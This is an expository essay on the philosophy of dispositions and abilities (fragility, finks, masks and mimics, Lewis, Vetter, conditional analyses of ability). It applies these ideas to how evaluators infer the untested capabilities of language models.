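# Dispositions, Abilities and Affordances: What an AI System Could Do Without Having Shown It

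## Potentials that need not show themselves

A wine glass that stands on a shelf for a century without breaking is still fragile, because fragility concerns what the glass would do if dropped. Computer programs also have properties of this sort. A language model, a program that writes text by predicting piece by piece what comes next, may be able to translate Welsh into English even if nobody has ever asked it to. Philosophers study such unshown potentials as dispositions, abilities and affordances. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) mostly call them capabilities, and they want to learn about the harmful ones before a system uses them.

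Past behaviour doesn't settle whether the glass is fragile or whether the model can translate. If the glass and a tough plastic tumbler have never been dropped, they have behaved the same way so far, but only the glass is fragile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) starts from the puzzle that objects can differ in their dispositions even when the behaviour that would distinguish them never takes place, which is partly why the philosopher Nelson Goodman found dispositions "ethereal". The same puzzle arises with two language models whose logs contain no Welsh. Their logs will look alike even if one model was trained on plenty of Welsh and the other on none.

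So the difference must lie in what the two things are like now. *The Metaphysics of Dispositions* (McKitrick, 1999) uses a glass to explain the usual terms. Fragility is the disposition, and shattering is its *manifestation*, the event in which it shows. A blow is the *stimulus condition*, the circumstance that triggers the manifestation. The properties of the glass that cause it to shatter when struck, such as its microstructure, form the *causal basis*. Philosophers also call the thing that has the potential, here the glass, the *bearer*.

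The same terms apply to the translator. The bearer is the model, the stimulus is a Welsh sentence with a request to translate it, and the manifestation is a correct English sentence. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) locate the causal basis in the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) and architecture (the layout of the computation that uses them).

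The philosophers Prior, Pargetter and Jackson give a more exact definition of causal basis in a 1982 paper, which the encyclopedia's entry quotes. They define the basis as the property, or bundle of properties, that together with the stimulus is causally sufficient for the manifestation. When a disposition is a matter of chance, the basis and the stimulus suffice only for the relevant *chance* of the manifestation. This matters for language models because the same Welsh sentence, sent twice, may produce a good translation and then a poor one. The parameters fix how probable each one is.

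We can know that something has a causal basis without understanding that basis. People packed glasses in straw long before anyone had a theory of brittle fracture. Voudouris and colleagues make the same point about AI, arguing that an evaluator can hold the system constant, vary the circumstances and record what happens without working out which computations inside the model produce the result.

The stimulus and the manifestation, though, are harder to specify than they seem. The encyclopedia's entry leaves open whether a glass shows its fragility by cracking or only by shattering, and whether twisting or shaking counts as a trigger. Defining "fragile" as "would break if something hit it" fails when packing material protects the glass or a bystander interferes. The Welsh case raises similar questions. Before any result can mean much, a tester has to decide whether a clumsy word-for-word rendering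 counts as a translation and whether the model must manage without a dictionary.

### The family of powers

Fragility and the capacity to translate seem related but not quite the same kind of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) calls any possibility inherent in a thing or an agent a *power*, and distinguishes several kinds. A *disposition* is a power to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, as a fragile glass breaks when struck. An *affordance*, a term from the psychologist J. J. Gibson, is a possibility for action that an object or environment offers an agent, such as walking on a trail. An *ability* is a power that relates an agent to an action, such as the power to speak French.

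Some philosophers have proposed that affordances and abilities are ultimately dispositions. The entry examines that hypothesis later and begins by counting dispositions as one member of the family.

The Welsh translator is hard to classify in this scheme. On the entry's definition, only agents have abilities, and the entry concedes that the boundaries of agency and of action are both contentious and vague. If a language model is not an agent, then strictly it has no abilities, though it may well have a disposition to produce good English when given Welsh. AI evaluators mostly avoid the issue by speaking of a *capability*, meaning what a system could achieve whether or not it has done so. The distinction still matters for testing. An evaluator can test a disposition by supplying the stimulus and watching what happens, but testing an ability normally requires the agent to try, and it is not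 obvious what trying would amount to in a language model. Even a human agent can have a general ability without being in a position to use it, as when a trained tennis player has no racquet nearby.

### What a language model consists of

The core of a language model is a mathematical function. It takes in text, called the *prompt*, as a series of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores depend on the model's *weights*, or parameters, which training adjusts step by step until the model predicts text well. Ordinary software then turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Picking the token is called *sampling*, and when it involves chance, the same prompt can lead to different answers.

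After the first round of training, developers usually continue with *fine-tuning*, which changes the model's weights by training it on a smaller, chosen set of examples. One use is *training to refuse*, which teaches the model to decline requests for things like bomb-making instructions. A refusal from such a model is poor evidence that it could not have complied.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls the software around the model the *harness*. The harness writes the prompts, processes the answers, keeps track of the state of a task, and connects the model to *tools* such as a web search or a program that runs code. It can also store notes, which van Duijn and colleagues compare to a person's notebook, and feed them back to the model when they become relevant. The model's long-term knowledge is stored in its weights, while its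 working memory is the *context window*, the stretch of text it can process at once.

A model's success on a test can depend on whether the relevant information comes from training or from the context window. Models that learned in training that A is B often fail to work out that B is A. For example, they can name a celebrity's parent but cannot name the celebrity when given the parent. Van Duijn and colleagues report that when both facts are in the context window, models reverse them without difficulty. A tester who saw only the failure might wrongly conclude that the model cannot grasp a symmetric relation at all, when the problem is how training stores facts.

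A new prompt or a different sampling method leaves the model's weights unchanged, rather like hitting a glass from another side. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which are the causal basis of the model's powers. This is closer to putting the glass back in the furnace, because anyone who tests the fine-tuned model is testing a somewhat different object.

Tools and filters also leave the weights unchanged, but they raise the question of which bearer the tester means. Voudouris and colleagues use the example of a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass stays fragile, but dropping the box tests the two together rather than the glass alone. Similarly, a bare model may be able to produce harmful text that the finished product's filters block. Voudouris and colleagues think no choice of bearer is universally correct, but the evaluator should state which one is being tested. That seems right,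 and it means that a public claim such as "the system cannot do this" may be true of an app and false of the model inside it.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguished potential from behaviour long before language models existed. *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (Chomsky, 1965) separates *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of their language, from *performance*, the use of that language in concrete situations. Recordings of natural speech contain false starts, broken rules and changes of plan in mid-sentence, but these are poor evidence that the speaker doesn't know English. People forget how a sentence began, or their attention wanders. Performance would reflect competence directly only in an ideal speaker without such limits.

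One of Chomsky's examples is a sentence about "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". Most readers get lost in it, but the grammar is ordinary English: the students recognized the boy, and the boy pointed out the man. Chomsky considers the sentence grammatical but low in what he calls acceptability, and he attributes such difficulties to things like limited memory rather than to the rules of the language. A reader who brackets the clauses with a pencil will usually understand the sentence without learning any more English, so the reader already had the competence when the first reading failed.

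Chomsky thought of competence as the system of rules a speaker has mastered, not as a disposition to respond, though he allowed that such dispositions could provide evidence about it. Competence in this sense is closer to the glass's microstructure than to its fragility. Voudouris and colleagues instead treat capability as the disposition and performance as its manifestation. On both views, competence is only one of several causes of performance. They differ over what would establish that a system has the competence. On Chomsky's view it would be rules at work inside the system, and on the dispositional view it would be a pattern in how the system responds as conditions change.

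Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt the distinction between performance and competence so that it does not presuppose human knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats in an exam performs well without competence, while one who knows the material but panics performs badly despite having it. They object that researchers use this distinction almost entirely to explain away language models' successes, while taking their failures at face value.

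Millière and Rathkopf give the example of Hu and Frank's 2024 experiments, which are close to Chomsky's own subject. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model is sensitive to the agreement between subject and verb. They can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask it to answer 1 or 2 to indicate the better sentence. Or they can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. Hu and Frank found that the two methods give different results and that models often do better when their probabilities are compared directly. The explicit question adds a task, judging sentences, which a model could be bad at even if it tracks agreement perfectly well.

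*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) goes further. It proposes that if the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models at all, competence most naturally lies in the probabilities a model assigns to strings of text, and performance in its answers to prompts. I think this is a little too quick, at least judging by the example of the glass. The model also produces these probabilities when somebody feeds it a sentence, so they are another manifestation, though one that fewer things can interfere with.

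Failures are still useful as evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) strikes about the right balance. It treats a single failed test item as an observation and not yet a diagnosis, because the model may have drawn an unlucky sample, the wording may have been ambiguous, or the marking software may have misread a correct answer. It therefore looks for stable patterns across groups of similar items. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) likewise counts a capability as present when a model's average score over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. It also separates *latent* capabilities, which prompting or direct intervention on the model can bring out, from *absent* ones, which the model could acquire only through training.

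These rules are sensible for reading test results, but they help less with the model that nobody has tested in Welsh, since it has no Welsh results to average. If it can translate Welsh, that is because of what its weights would do with a Welsh sentence.

But someone who blames every failure on the prompt can credit a model with any competence they like. A fairer procedure, illustrated by Chomsky's sentence, is to name the obstacle, remove it, and see whether success follows, as it does for the reader with the pencil. When a model keeps failing after testers have varied the prompts, drawn many samples and supplied the obvious tools, the simplest explanation is that it lacks the capability, though that explanation can still be wrong.

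Evaluators have to make this kind of inference because they see performances and must judge potentials. A *benchmark*, a fixed set of test items with an overall score, records what one system did under one arrangement of prompts, sampling and software. The people who rely on the score want to know what the system would do under other arrangements, including those that a determined user might find later. Some tests are also too dangerous to run. Voudouris and colleagues describe a system that could produce a harmful chemical synthesis route but never reveals this, because no safe set-up brings it out. They compare the evaluator's position to that of engineers who estimate the strength of a material without pulling it apart. Engineers know which forces matter and how to measure them, but Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a mature theory of what makes a task hard for language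 models.

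## Dispositions and the conditions that trigger them

It seems natural to explain the fragility of a glass that nobody has ever struck by describing what would happen if somebody struck it. For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers thought that this kind of description fully explained fragility and every other disposition. Most have since changed their minds, for reasons that directly affect how much anyone can learn by striking a glass.

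Early attempts to define dispositions used too weak a sense of "if". In the 1930s, Rudolf Carnap hoped to express scientific claims in terms of observation and elementary logic. His rule for "soluble" was that if a thing goes into water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this rule covers only things that do go into water, so it leaves open whether a sugar lump that stays dry is soluble.

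Philosophers then turned to *counterfactual conditionals*, sentences about what would happen if something else happened. On the usual account, "if A happened, B would happen" is true when B happens in every possible situation that includes A and otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one. This gives the *simple conditional analysis*:

An object x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M if C happened.

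M stands for the manifestation and C for the stimulus condition. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed the analysis. Its "if and only if" means that everything with the disposition would respond to the stimulus and that everything that would respond has the disposition, so one counterexample to either claim refutes the analysis.

### Finks, masks and mimics

C. B. Martin published the most famous counterexample in 1994, after it had circulated for years as folklore. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagines a dead wire connected to an *electro-fink*, a machine that senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live. If a conductor touched this wire, current would flow. The conditional is therefore true, yet the wire is dead as long as nothing comes near it, so the right-to-left claim fails. The machine can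 also run in reverse, making a live wire dead the moment a conductor arrives. The wire is then live before contact although the conditional is false, so the left-to-right claim fails. Schrenk (2010), in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, credits Martin with showing that the conditional is neither sufficient nor necessary for the disposition.

A sceptic might object that if the machine needs even a moment to work, the live wire conducts for that moment and so shows its disposition, while a machine that needed no time would have to work by magic. David Lewis answers this in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) by choosing a manifestation that takes a while, such as a current strong enough and long enough to electrocute someone. An ordinary fast circuit-breaker can cut off such a current partway. A glass also takes time to break, because tiny cracks have to build up, so anything that toughened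 it quickly enough would save it.

Mark Johnston described a different kind of interference in 1992. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material would not break if someone struck it. The packing is a *mask*, which leaves the glass itself unchanged but blocks the process that would lead from the blow to the breakage. The glass is still fragile but the conditional is false, so the left-to-right claim fails again. Alexander Bird's *antidotes* (1998) work the same way. A poison is still disposed to kill whoever swallows it, even though someone who also takes the antidote would survive.

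In the case of a *mimic*, the conditional is true but the object lacks the disposition. Lewis tells a story, which he credits more or less to Daniel Nolan, about a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. The Hater of Styrofoam hears the sound, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if someone struck it, but that doesn't make it fragile, so the right-to-left claim fails.

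The Hater is a far-fetched example, but interference is common. People often protect fragile valuables with packing, and testers of AI systems also encounter masks, finks and mimics. So we can't defend the simple analysis by saying that its exceptions are rare.

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the conditional analysis by denying that these cases are exceptions to it. In their view, the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck. It has a different disposition, to break when struck without packing, and the matching conditional is true of it. Choi likewise accepts that the dish near the Hater is disposed to break when struck. An attraction of this approach is that it treats every case in the same way. In *Minkish dispositions*, Hájek partly agrees, arguing that finks refute the conditional as an account of ordinary disposition talk, but not as an account of the philosophers' formula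 "disposed to M when C".

This defence implies that wrapping a glass can remove one of its dispositions without changing the glass itself. Lewis finds this unacceptable and argues against it with an example. A sorcerer takes a liking to one fragile glass from a production line. He does nothing to it, but he is resolved to cast a spell that toughens it if anyone ever strikes it. Another glass from the same line is identical in every internal respect but has no such protector, and it is plainly disposed to break when struck. Since the two glasses are duplicates, Lewis concludes that the sorcerer's glass is also disposed to break when struck, even though it wouldn't break. The argument depends on the principle that duplicates under the same laws of nature share their dispositions, which some philosophers reject.

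Anyone who adds "other things being equal" to the conditional has to specify which other things. Several critics, including Martin, suspect that the phrase will end up meaning "unless something stops the glass from breaking". The analysis would then amount to the trivial claim that a fragile glass would break if struck unless it didn't break.

### Keeping the causal basis in place

Lewis keeps the conditional and builds the causal basis into it. Suppose a glass has some internal property B, such as its microstructure, that would combine with a blow to break it. The sorcerer would protect his glass by removing B, so Lewis asks what would happen if someone struck the glass and it *kept* B for long enough to finish breaking. This is a stranger supposition than the blow alone, because the sorcerer would intervene, but the glass would clearly break under it, and so the glass is fragile.

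Lewis requires the glass to keep B, and also requires the blow and B together to cause the manifestation. Without the second requirement, a tough glass that a machine would make fragile at the moment of impact would wrongly count as fragile already. B could be its green colour, since the glass would stay green and break if struck, even though the colour has nothing to do with the breaking. A glass that has half of what it takes to be fragile, and would get the other half from a blow, would still wrongly count as fragile now, because the half it has would be among the causes of the breaking. To exclude this case, Lewis requires B to be everything that the glass's own internal properties contribute to the cause.

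On the full analysis, x is disposed to M when C happens if and only if x has some intrinsic property B such that, if C happened and x kept B long enough, C and B would together cause x to M, and B would be all that x itself contributed. A property is intrinsic, roughly, if having it doesn't depend on anything outside the thing that has it.

Holding the whole internal state of the glass fixed would ruin the analysis. A glass whose internal state did not change at all under a blow could not bend, vibrate or crack, so it would never break.

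The reformed analysis handles both cycles of the electro-fink. The live wire on the reverse cycle has an internal state that would make it conduct if the state lasted, and the dead wire has no such state. The analysis has more trouble with masks and mimics. The packed glass would keep its microstructure when struck and still not break. The styrofoam dish would keep the structure that produces the sound, and because that structure would help cause the tearing, the analysis apparently counts the dish as disposed to break.

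Lewis replies that the only problem in these cases is a careless description of the stimulus or the manifestation. On his account, a poison is disposed to kill when someone swallows it without its antidote, and fragile things break by a direct and standard process, which doesn't involve the Hater. Lewis doesn't require directness for every disposition, because HIV would then not count as a lethal virus. It disables the body's defences so that other infections kill the patient, yet everyone still calls it lethal.

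This has some merit, but it is hard to reconcile with the sorcerer case. If the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without packing, then it lacks the disposition to break when struck, which its unpacked twin certainly has. But Lewis's own principle says that twins are disposed alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out this tension, and adds that Lewis needs a separate device for each kind of interference, while Choi and Gundersen need only one. According to *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, the standard view is now that the conditional analysis is false, and finks and masks are among the main reasons.

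### Counting the cases

In *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), Manley and Wasserman argue that conditional analyses face five further problems even after repairs for finks and masks. One involves a sturdy concrete block with an Achilles' heel. The block withstands almost everything, but if it lands on one particular corner, at just the right angle and with just the right force, a chain reaction breaks it.

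"Fragile" can't be defined by one very exact conditional that specifies the height of the drop, the hardness of the floor and the density of the air. A block that isn't fragile may happen to break in exactly those conditions. A crystal glass might survive that one drop and break in all the others, so a fragile thing needn't satisfy every such conditional.

Another problem is that fragility comes in degrees (a champagne glass is more fragile than a tumbler), while a conditional is either true or false. Manley and Wasserman therefore replace the single conditional with many. They propose that x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M in a suitable proportion of *C-cases*. A C-case is one specific way the stimulus could occur, including every detail that causally affects the manifestation. The conversational context helps determine what proportion is suitable.

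Suppose a wine glass and a tumbler are each tested with blows to the side at ten forces, from 10 to 100 newtons in steps of 10. The wine glass breaks at 30 newtons or more, and the tumbler at 80 or more. Suppose also that the tumbler has a weak rim and breaks from any blow there of 20 newtons or more, while the wine glass is equally strong all over.

| Cases counted | Wine glass breaks in | Tumbler breaks in |
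|---|---|---|
| Ten blows to the side | 8 of 10 (80%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| The same blows in ten settings each, one of them a box of straw that prevents any breakage | 72 of 100 (72%) | 27 of 100 (27%) |
| Ten blows to the rim | 8 of 10 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |

Judged by blows to the side, the wine glass is more fragile than the tumbler. Whether the tumbler counts as fragile at all depends on the speaker's standard. If a glass must break in half the cases, only the wine glass is fragile. Someone buying glasses for a children's party might require breakage in only a quarter of cases, which would make both fragile. The straw, which is a mask, lowers the percentages a little but doesn't change these results. Mimics also have little effect. If a steel bar breaks in only one of the ten settings, because a vandal there would smash it after any blow, it breaks in at most 10 of 100 cases, which is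 too few to count as fragile by either standard.

The suitable proportion need not be a majority. Manley and Wasserman imagine a man who is disposed to become violent in the evening and does so about one evening in three.

Barbara Vetter shows in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* (2011) that chance causes trouble for this account. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, a dropped plate always has a tiny chance of flying off sideways. A more extreme example is an object with a 99% chance of breaking in every case where it is dropped. "It would break" is then false in every case, because the closest possible situations always include some in which the object survives. The account therefore counts the object as breaking in zero per cent of the cases, although it is obviously fragile.

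Manley and Wasserman answer by replacing "would break" with "would probably break". Vetter objects that speakers then need two standards, one for how many cases and another for how probable breaking is in each. She prefers to make the cases completely specific. Each case then includes the whole history of a possible world, centred on the object and the time of the drop, so the object either breaks in it or does not. A 99% chance of breaking becomes breakage in about 99% of the cases. Her version seems better, if only because it accounts for chance with one standard instead of two.

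A harder problem is how to count the C-cases. There are infinitely many forces between 10 and 100 newtons, and in the mathematical sense, as many of them break the tumbler as don't. Manley and Wasserman point out that people also compare infinite sets in other ways. For example, there are in some sense fewer points between one and two metres along a line than between two and a hundred. They suggest that physics or objective probability might supply a similar measure for C-cases, though they have doubts, and they add that talk about dispositions is vague enough not to need a single correct measure.

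That reply works well for two glasses whose ranking by fragility stays the same under any reasonable weighting. It works less well for the tumbler with the weak rim, which counts as the more fragile of the two only if more than five blows in six land on the rim. Someone has to decide how much weight to give each kind of blow before comparing the glasses.

### Many triggers, or none

Heat, twisting and a singer's high note can also break a glass, though the table leaves them out. A *single-track* disposition has one kind of stimulus and one kind of manifestation, while a *many-track* disposition has several such pairs. The idea of many-track dispositions goes back to Ryle's work of 1949, and most metaphysicians now accept it, though E. J. Lowe denied that any disposition could have more than one track. Electric charge is a standard example, because an electron is disposed to undergo a different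 force at each distance from a given charge, so infinitely many conditionals are associated with this one property.

Tracks are easy to miscount. "Poisonous" usually means poisonous to humans, and being poisonous to dogs is a different disposition, so "poisonous" doesn't have three tracks just because arsenic might kill humans, dogs and birds.

Some dispositions don't seem to have a trigger. A loquacious person talks when happy, when sad, in company and alone, and a drainpipe may just be disposed to leak. Manley and Wasserman can allow for this by counting *all* situations as C-cases, but then the "suitable" proportion of cases has to vary widely. Vetter estimates that a typical fragile thing breaks in at least 70% of the cases in which someone drops it, but in less than 1% of all the situations it could be in, since in most of those it is sitting undisturbed in a cupboard. If the suitable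 proportion can be anywhere from nearly none to nearly all, we learn little from it about what dispositions have in common.

Vetter's own proposal, in *Dispositions without Conditionals* (2014), is to define a disposition by its manifestation alone, without a stimulus. Fragility is then the disposition to break, and a fragile thing is one that can easily break. "Easily" again depends on a proportion of possible cases, but now the cases include every kind of circumstance. If the two glasses above receive a blow to the side in one situation out of a hundred and stand safely on a shelf in the others, the wine glass breaks in 0.8% of situations and the tumbler in 0.3%. The wine glass is still more fragile by this measure, though both proportions are tiny.

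Some dispositions require even less. A thing is *breakable* if it breaks in at least one possible case, so the concrete block with the Achilles' heel is breakable without being fragile. In 2015, Vetter developed this idea into a general theory of *potentialities*, which she summarises in *Perceiving Potentiality*. On her account, a champagne glass and a rock both have the potentiality to break, but to very different degrees, and "fragile" applies only above a threshold that depends on context. She also takes potentialities to be basic, so she does not reduce them to a causal basis plus some fact about what is possible.

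Vetter's account still has a place for the stimulus, sometimes as part of the manifestation. Claustrophobia and fear of heights both manifest as anxiety, but Vetter treats claustrophobia as the disposition to be made anxious by enclosed rooms and fear of heights as the disposition to be made anxious by heights. In other cases, the stimulus is a separate fact about what usually causes the manifestation, as when extreme heat ignites wood. The variety of triggering circumstances also matters. Ann loses her temper whenever anyone shouts at her and never otherwise. Betty sometimes loses hers when people shout, when they stare, or when she misses the dessert she wanted. Even if they get angry equally often, Vetter judges Betty more irascible because it is harder to avoid setting her off.

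Manley and Wasserman object that she can't make sense of plain statements like "John is disposed to sneeze when near flowers". She begins her answer with 226 relevant uses of "disposed to" from a large collection of American English. The subject was an agent in 221 of them, and the phrase most often meant something like "willing to". Only six uses involved "if" or "when", and none of the 226 ascribed a lasting tendency to an inanimate object. She concludes that philosophers' intuitions about "disposed to M when C" come from their own theory and can't be evidence for it. That weakens the objection, but John's allergy is real whatever the phrase means, so she has to use the complex manifestation again and say that he can easily be caused by flowers to sneeze.

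Another worry is that possibility is too weak, since a lump of sugar dissolves every time it is put in water. Vetter agrees that it does, but attributes this regularity to the laws that govern dissolving, not to what it is to have a disposition. A substance that dissolved only occasionally, for no discernible reason, would still be soluble in the ordinary sense. She doesn't claim that her view solves the problems of finks and masks. A glass in bubble wrap can't easily break, in one sense of "can", so she too has to hold the glass's internal make-up fixed and let its surroundings vary.

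Her proposal also brings dispositions closer to abilities, which philosophers such as Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara have tried to reduce to dispositions.

### Dispositions that depend on surroundings

Lewis's principle that duplicates are disposed alike makes every disposition intrinsic. He supports it with the case of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is still dangerous to annoy because his very big brother is neither weak nor a pacifist. Lewis doesn't want to say that Willie is disposed to hurt people who annoy him. The disposition and its causal basis belong to the brother.

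McKitrick argued in 2003 that many dispositions are extrinsic. A key has the power to open a particular door, and it loses that power when someone changes the lock, although the key itself hasn't changed. A city can become vulnerable when its outer defences fail. Bill Clinton is recognisable, but he would not be if everybody forgot him.

Vetter distinguishes three potentialities in the example of the key. The key by itself has an intrinsic potentiality to open locks of a certain shape, which it would have even if no such lock existed. The key and the door together have a joint potentiality for the one to open the other. Because of that joint potentiality, the key also has an extrinsic potentiality to open *this* door. Recognisability is less particular, she notes, because Clinton needs only some group of people who would recognise him, no matter which. Much of the dispute over whether "the"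 disposition is intrinsic goes away once we say whether a claim concerns the key alone or the key together with the door. Likewise, the danger in Willie's case comes from the two brothers together, since Willie alone is harmless.

Philosophers also disagree about interference that comes from within the object. Choi imagines a glass with the usual fragile microstructure and a further internal property that would destroy that microstructure at the first blow. He holds that this glass is not fragile, because its own make-up protects it. Critics such as Randolph Clarke disagree. Lewis's analysis implies, and he accepts, that the glass is disposed to break when struck and also disposed *not* to break when struck, though only the second disposition would ever show.

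### What a blow can prove

Vetter points out that a single breakage shows that a glass was breakable, since "breakable" requires only one case. It doesn't show that the glass was fragile, because things that aren't fragile, such as steel bridges, also break sometimes. To support a claim of fragility, a tester needs breakages across a reasonable range of blows, or a good reason to think the blow was ordinary and the glass had no special weak spot.

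Even the modest conclusion holds only for the time of the test. Current flowing through Martin's wire shows that the wire is live now, but leaves open whether it was live a second ago. Lewis describes a subtler change, in which a glass has one causal basis for fragility and a blow would instantly replace it with another. The glass was fragile before the blow and it breaks, but the breaking doesn't display that earlier fragility. Anyone who wants to know what the glass was like before the test has to show that the test didn't alter it.

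The tester must also look at how the glass broke. Someone who saw only the pieces of the styrofoam dish might call it fragile, but not if they had seen the Hater break it. An indirect route to the result can still count, though, as HIV shows. Which routes count depends on what the disposition word means, so the tester should decide that before the test.

We learn less when a glass survives a blow than when it breaks. The glass may be tough, packing may have protected it, a sorcerer may have been watching, or the blow may have been too light. In the invented example, a tester who never hit the sides of the two glasses with more than 20 newtons would see no difference between them. Stronger and more varied blows help, as does removing whatever might protect the glass. Enough blows can support the claim that a glass is *robust*, meaning that it stays whole in most cases, provided they are a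 fair sample of the relevant cases. They can't by themselves establish that it is unbreakable, because an unbreakable glass would survive in every case, including when struck at any corner or angle nobody tried.

Striking the glass may also destroy it, which defeats the purpose if the test was meant to decide whether to use it. The alternative is to strike a twin. That works if the two are alike inside, and it avoids interference from sorcerers or packing that protect only one of the glasses. Rooij and Schulz (2021), in *Natural Kinds and Dispositions*, analyse disposition claims in a way that suits this practice. Following a suggestion of Quine's, they hold that a particular drop of liquid is flammable because it belongs to a kind whose members burn in the right conditions, and they base this on a causal connection between the kind and the burning. Evidence from other drops then bears on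 this one. Evidence from a twin glass is weaker if the original has a hairline crack that the twin lacks.

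## Abilities: trying, succeeding and control

A tester will learn very little about how well a tennis player can serve if the player refuses to try or serves badly on purpose.

On many accounts, an agent's attempt triggers an ability, as a blow triggers a glass's fragility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts speaking French as an ability but not understanding French, because an ability has to relate an agent to an action, and understanding a sentence is not typically an action. Other philosophers use the word more broadly. Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, also counts smelling and digesting as abilities, though she calls them non-agentive and analyses them separately.

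Ability also seems to differ from knowing how to do something. A retired ski instructor who is no longer fit enough to ski can still teach others, so she apparently still knows how to ski but has lost the ability. Philosophers who think that know-how requires ability can reply that she has kept the ability in one sense, because she would still ski well in some other circumstances.

### Several senses of "can"

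A trained tennis player without a racquet has only the *general ability* to serve. At the service line, with racquet and ball in hand, she also has the *specific ability*, because she has everything she needs to serve. Philosophers disagree about which ability explains the other. Some hold that a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity. John Maier holds instead that having a general ability means having the specific one in a certain range of circumstances.

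Simon Kittle points out that "general" can also describe how many circumstances an ability works in. If a tennis player can serve only on a well-kept court, with little wind and no distractions, her ability is *local*. A player who can serve almost anywhere has a more *global* one. Both players keep their abilities at home in bed, so a local ability can still be general in the sense that a person has it without an opportunity to use it.

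Anyone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six, at least in the sense that she did it. Alfred Mele calls this a *simple ability* and contrasts it with an *intentional ability*, which requires some control over the result. How much control it requires is disputed, and the two kinds of ability may differ only in degree.

Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes *narrow* from *wide* abilities. A narrow ability depends only on what the agent is like inside, so exact duplicates under the same laws of nature share it. A wide ability also depends on the agent's surroundings. When a thief steals Jane's bicycle, Jane keeps her narrow ability to ride but loses the wide one. This distinction differs from the one between general and specific ability, because Vihvelin allows an agent to have a general ability while temporarily lacking the narrow one. A pianist under anaesthetic lacks the internal state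 she needs to play, but she still has the general ability because she has the narrow one at most other times.

### Succeeding if one tries

The best-known theory of ability is the *conditional analysis*:

S has the ability to A if and only if S would A if S tried to A.

David Hume suggested something like this analysis in 1748, when he wrote of liberty that "if we choose to move, we also may", and G. E. Moore developed the idea in 1912. The analysis gets many cases right. It correctly implies that most people can raise an arm, because they would if they tried, and that they can't jump over a house, because they would fail if they tried. The encyclopedia's entry adds that anyone who rejects the analysis has to explain why it comes so close to the truth.

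In 1968, Keith Lehrer published a counterexample to the claim that a person is able to do whatever they would do if they chose to. A man is offered a bowl of small round red sweets, but he has such a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, that he cannot touch one. If he had chosen to take a sweet, he would have taken it, because the aversion would not have been holding him back. So the conditional is true, but he lacks the ability. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, mention a similar case about a man in a coma. If he tried to take a walk, he would be conscious and so would walk, but he cannot take a walk now.

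Some philosophers reply that the man with the aversion has the ability in a non-psychological sense, since his hand works. But people don't ordinarily set psychological obstacles aside when they say that someone can do something. Donald Davidson tried to repair the analysis by replacing the attempt with desires and beliefs that would make the action rational. This doesn't help with Lehrer's case, because the man would take a red sweet if he wanted one, but his aversion prevents him from wanting one.

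In J. L. Austin's example, a good golfer attempts an easy putt and misses. Because she did try, what would have happened if she had tried is what actually happened, so it is false that she would have holed the ball. Yet she presumably had the ability to hole it. If so, satisfying the conditional is not necessary for having an ability either.

A defender can say that the conditional analysis concerns specific ability, which the golfer lacked on that stroke, while she kept her general ability to hole such putts. This implies that anyone who tries a shot and misses was unable to make that shot. But, as Mandelkern and colleagues observe, it sounds natural to say that a golfer is able to make this shot right now, though he might miss if he tries.

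In another of their cases, trying prevents success. David, a healthy man, can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and breathe abnormally.

### Trying something else

Mandelkern and colleagues draw the moral that the agent need not try to do the very thing in question. Their *act conditional analysis* runs as follows:

An agent S can do A if and only if some action is practically available to S such that, if S tried to do that action, S would do A.

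David can breathe normally because he would do so if he tried to do something else, for example work on a paper. A skilled golfer aimed to the left of a tree and lost his ball to a freak gust of wind. He was able to make the shot because he would have made it if he had aimed to the right. The man with the aversion can't take a sweet because taking one isn't practically available to him.

Much depends on what "practically available" means. Mandelkern and colleagues explore this with a case that Timothy Williamson suggested. Lizzie faces a hundred buttons, exactly one of which wins a prize. She has one push and doesn't know which button to choose. Suppose the winning button is number seven. If she tried to push it, she would succeed and win the prize. It seems wrong to say that Lizzie is able to win, so pushing button seven must not count as available to her. But "Lizzie can push button seven"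 is plainly true, and that requires pushing it to be available.

They propose that which actions are available depends on the ability under discussion. An action typically counts as available if the agent could reasonably settle on it as a way of doing the thing, or of not doing it, which requires her to know that it is such a way. Lizzie doesn't know that pushing button seven is a way to win, but she does know that it is a way to push button seven.

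They also allow an "objective" reading of "can" on which all the facts count, including those the agent doesn't know. A bystander might say that Lizzie can win, since she only has to push the seventh button. Even on this reading, an agent needs skill. Suppose a darts expert and a small child, Susie, don't know that their darts are slightly heavier than usual. The expert can hit the bullseye, since he only has to compensate for the weight. But it sounds wrong to say the same of Susie, who has never got a dart to stick in the board.

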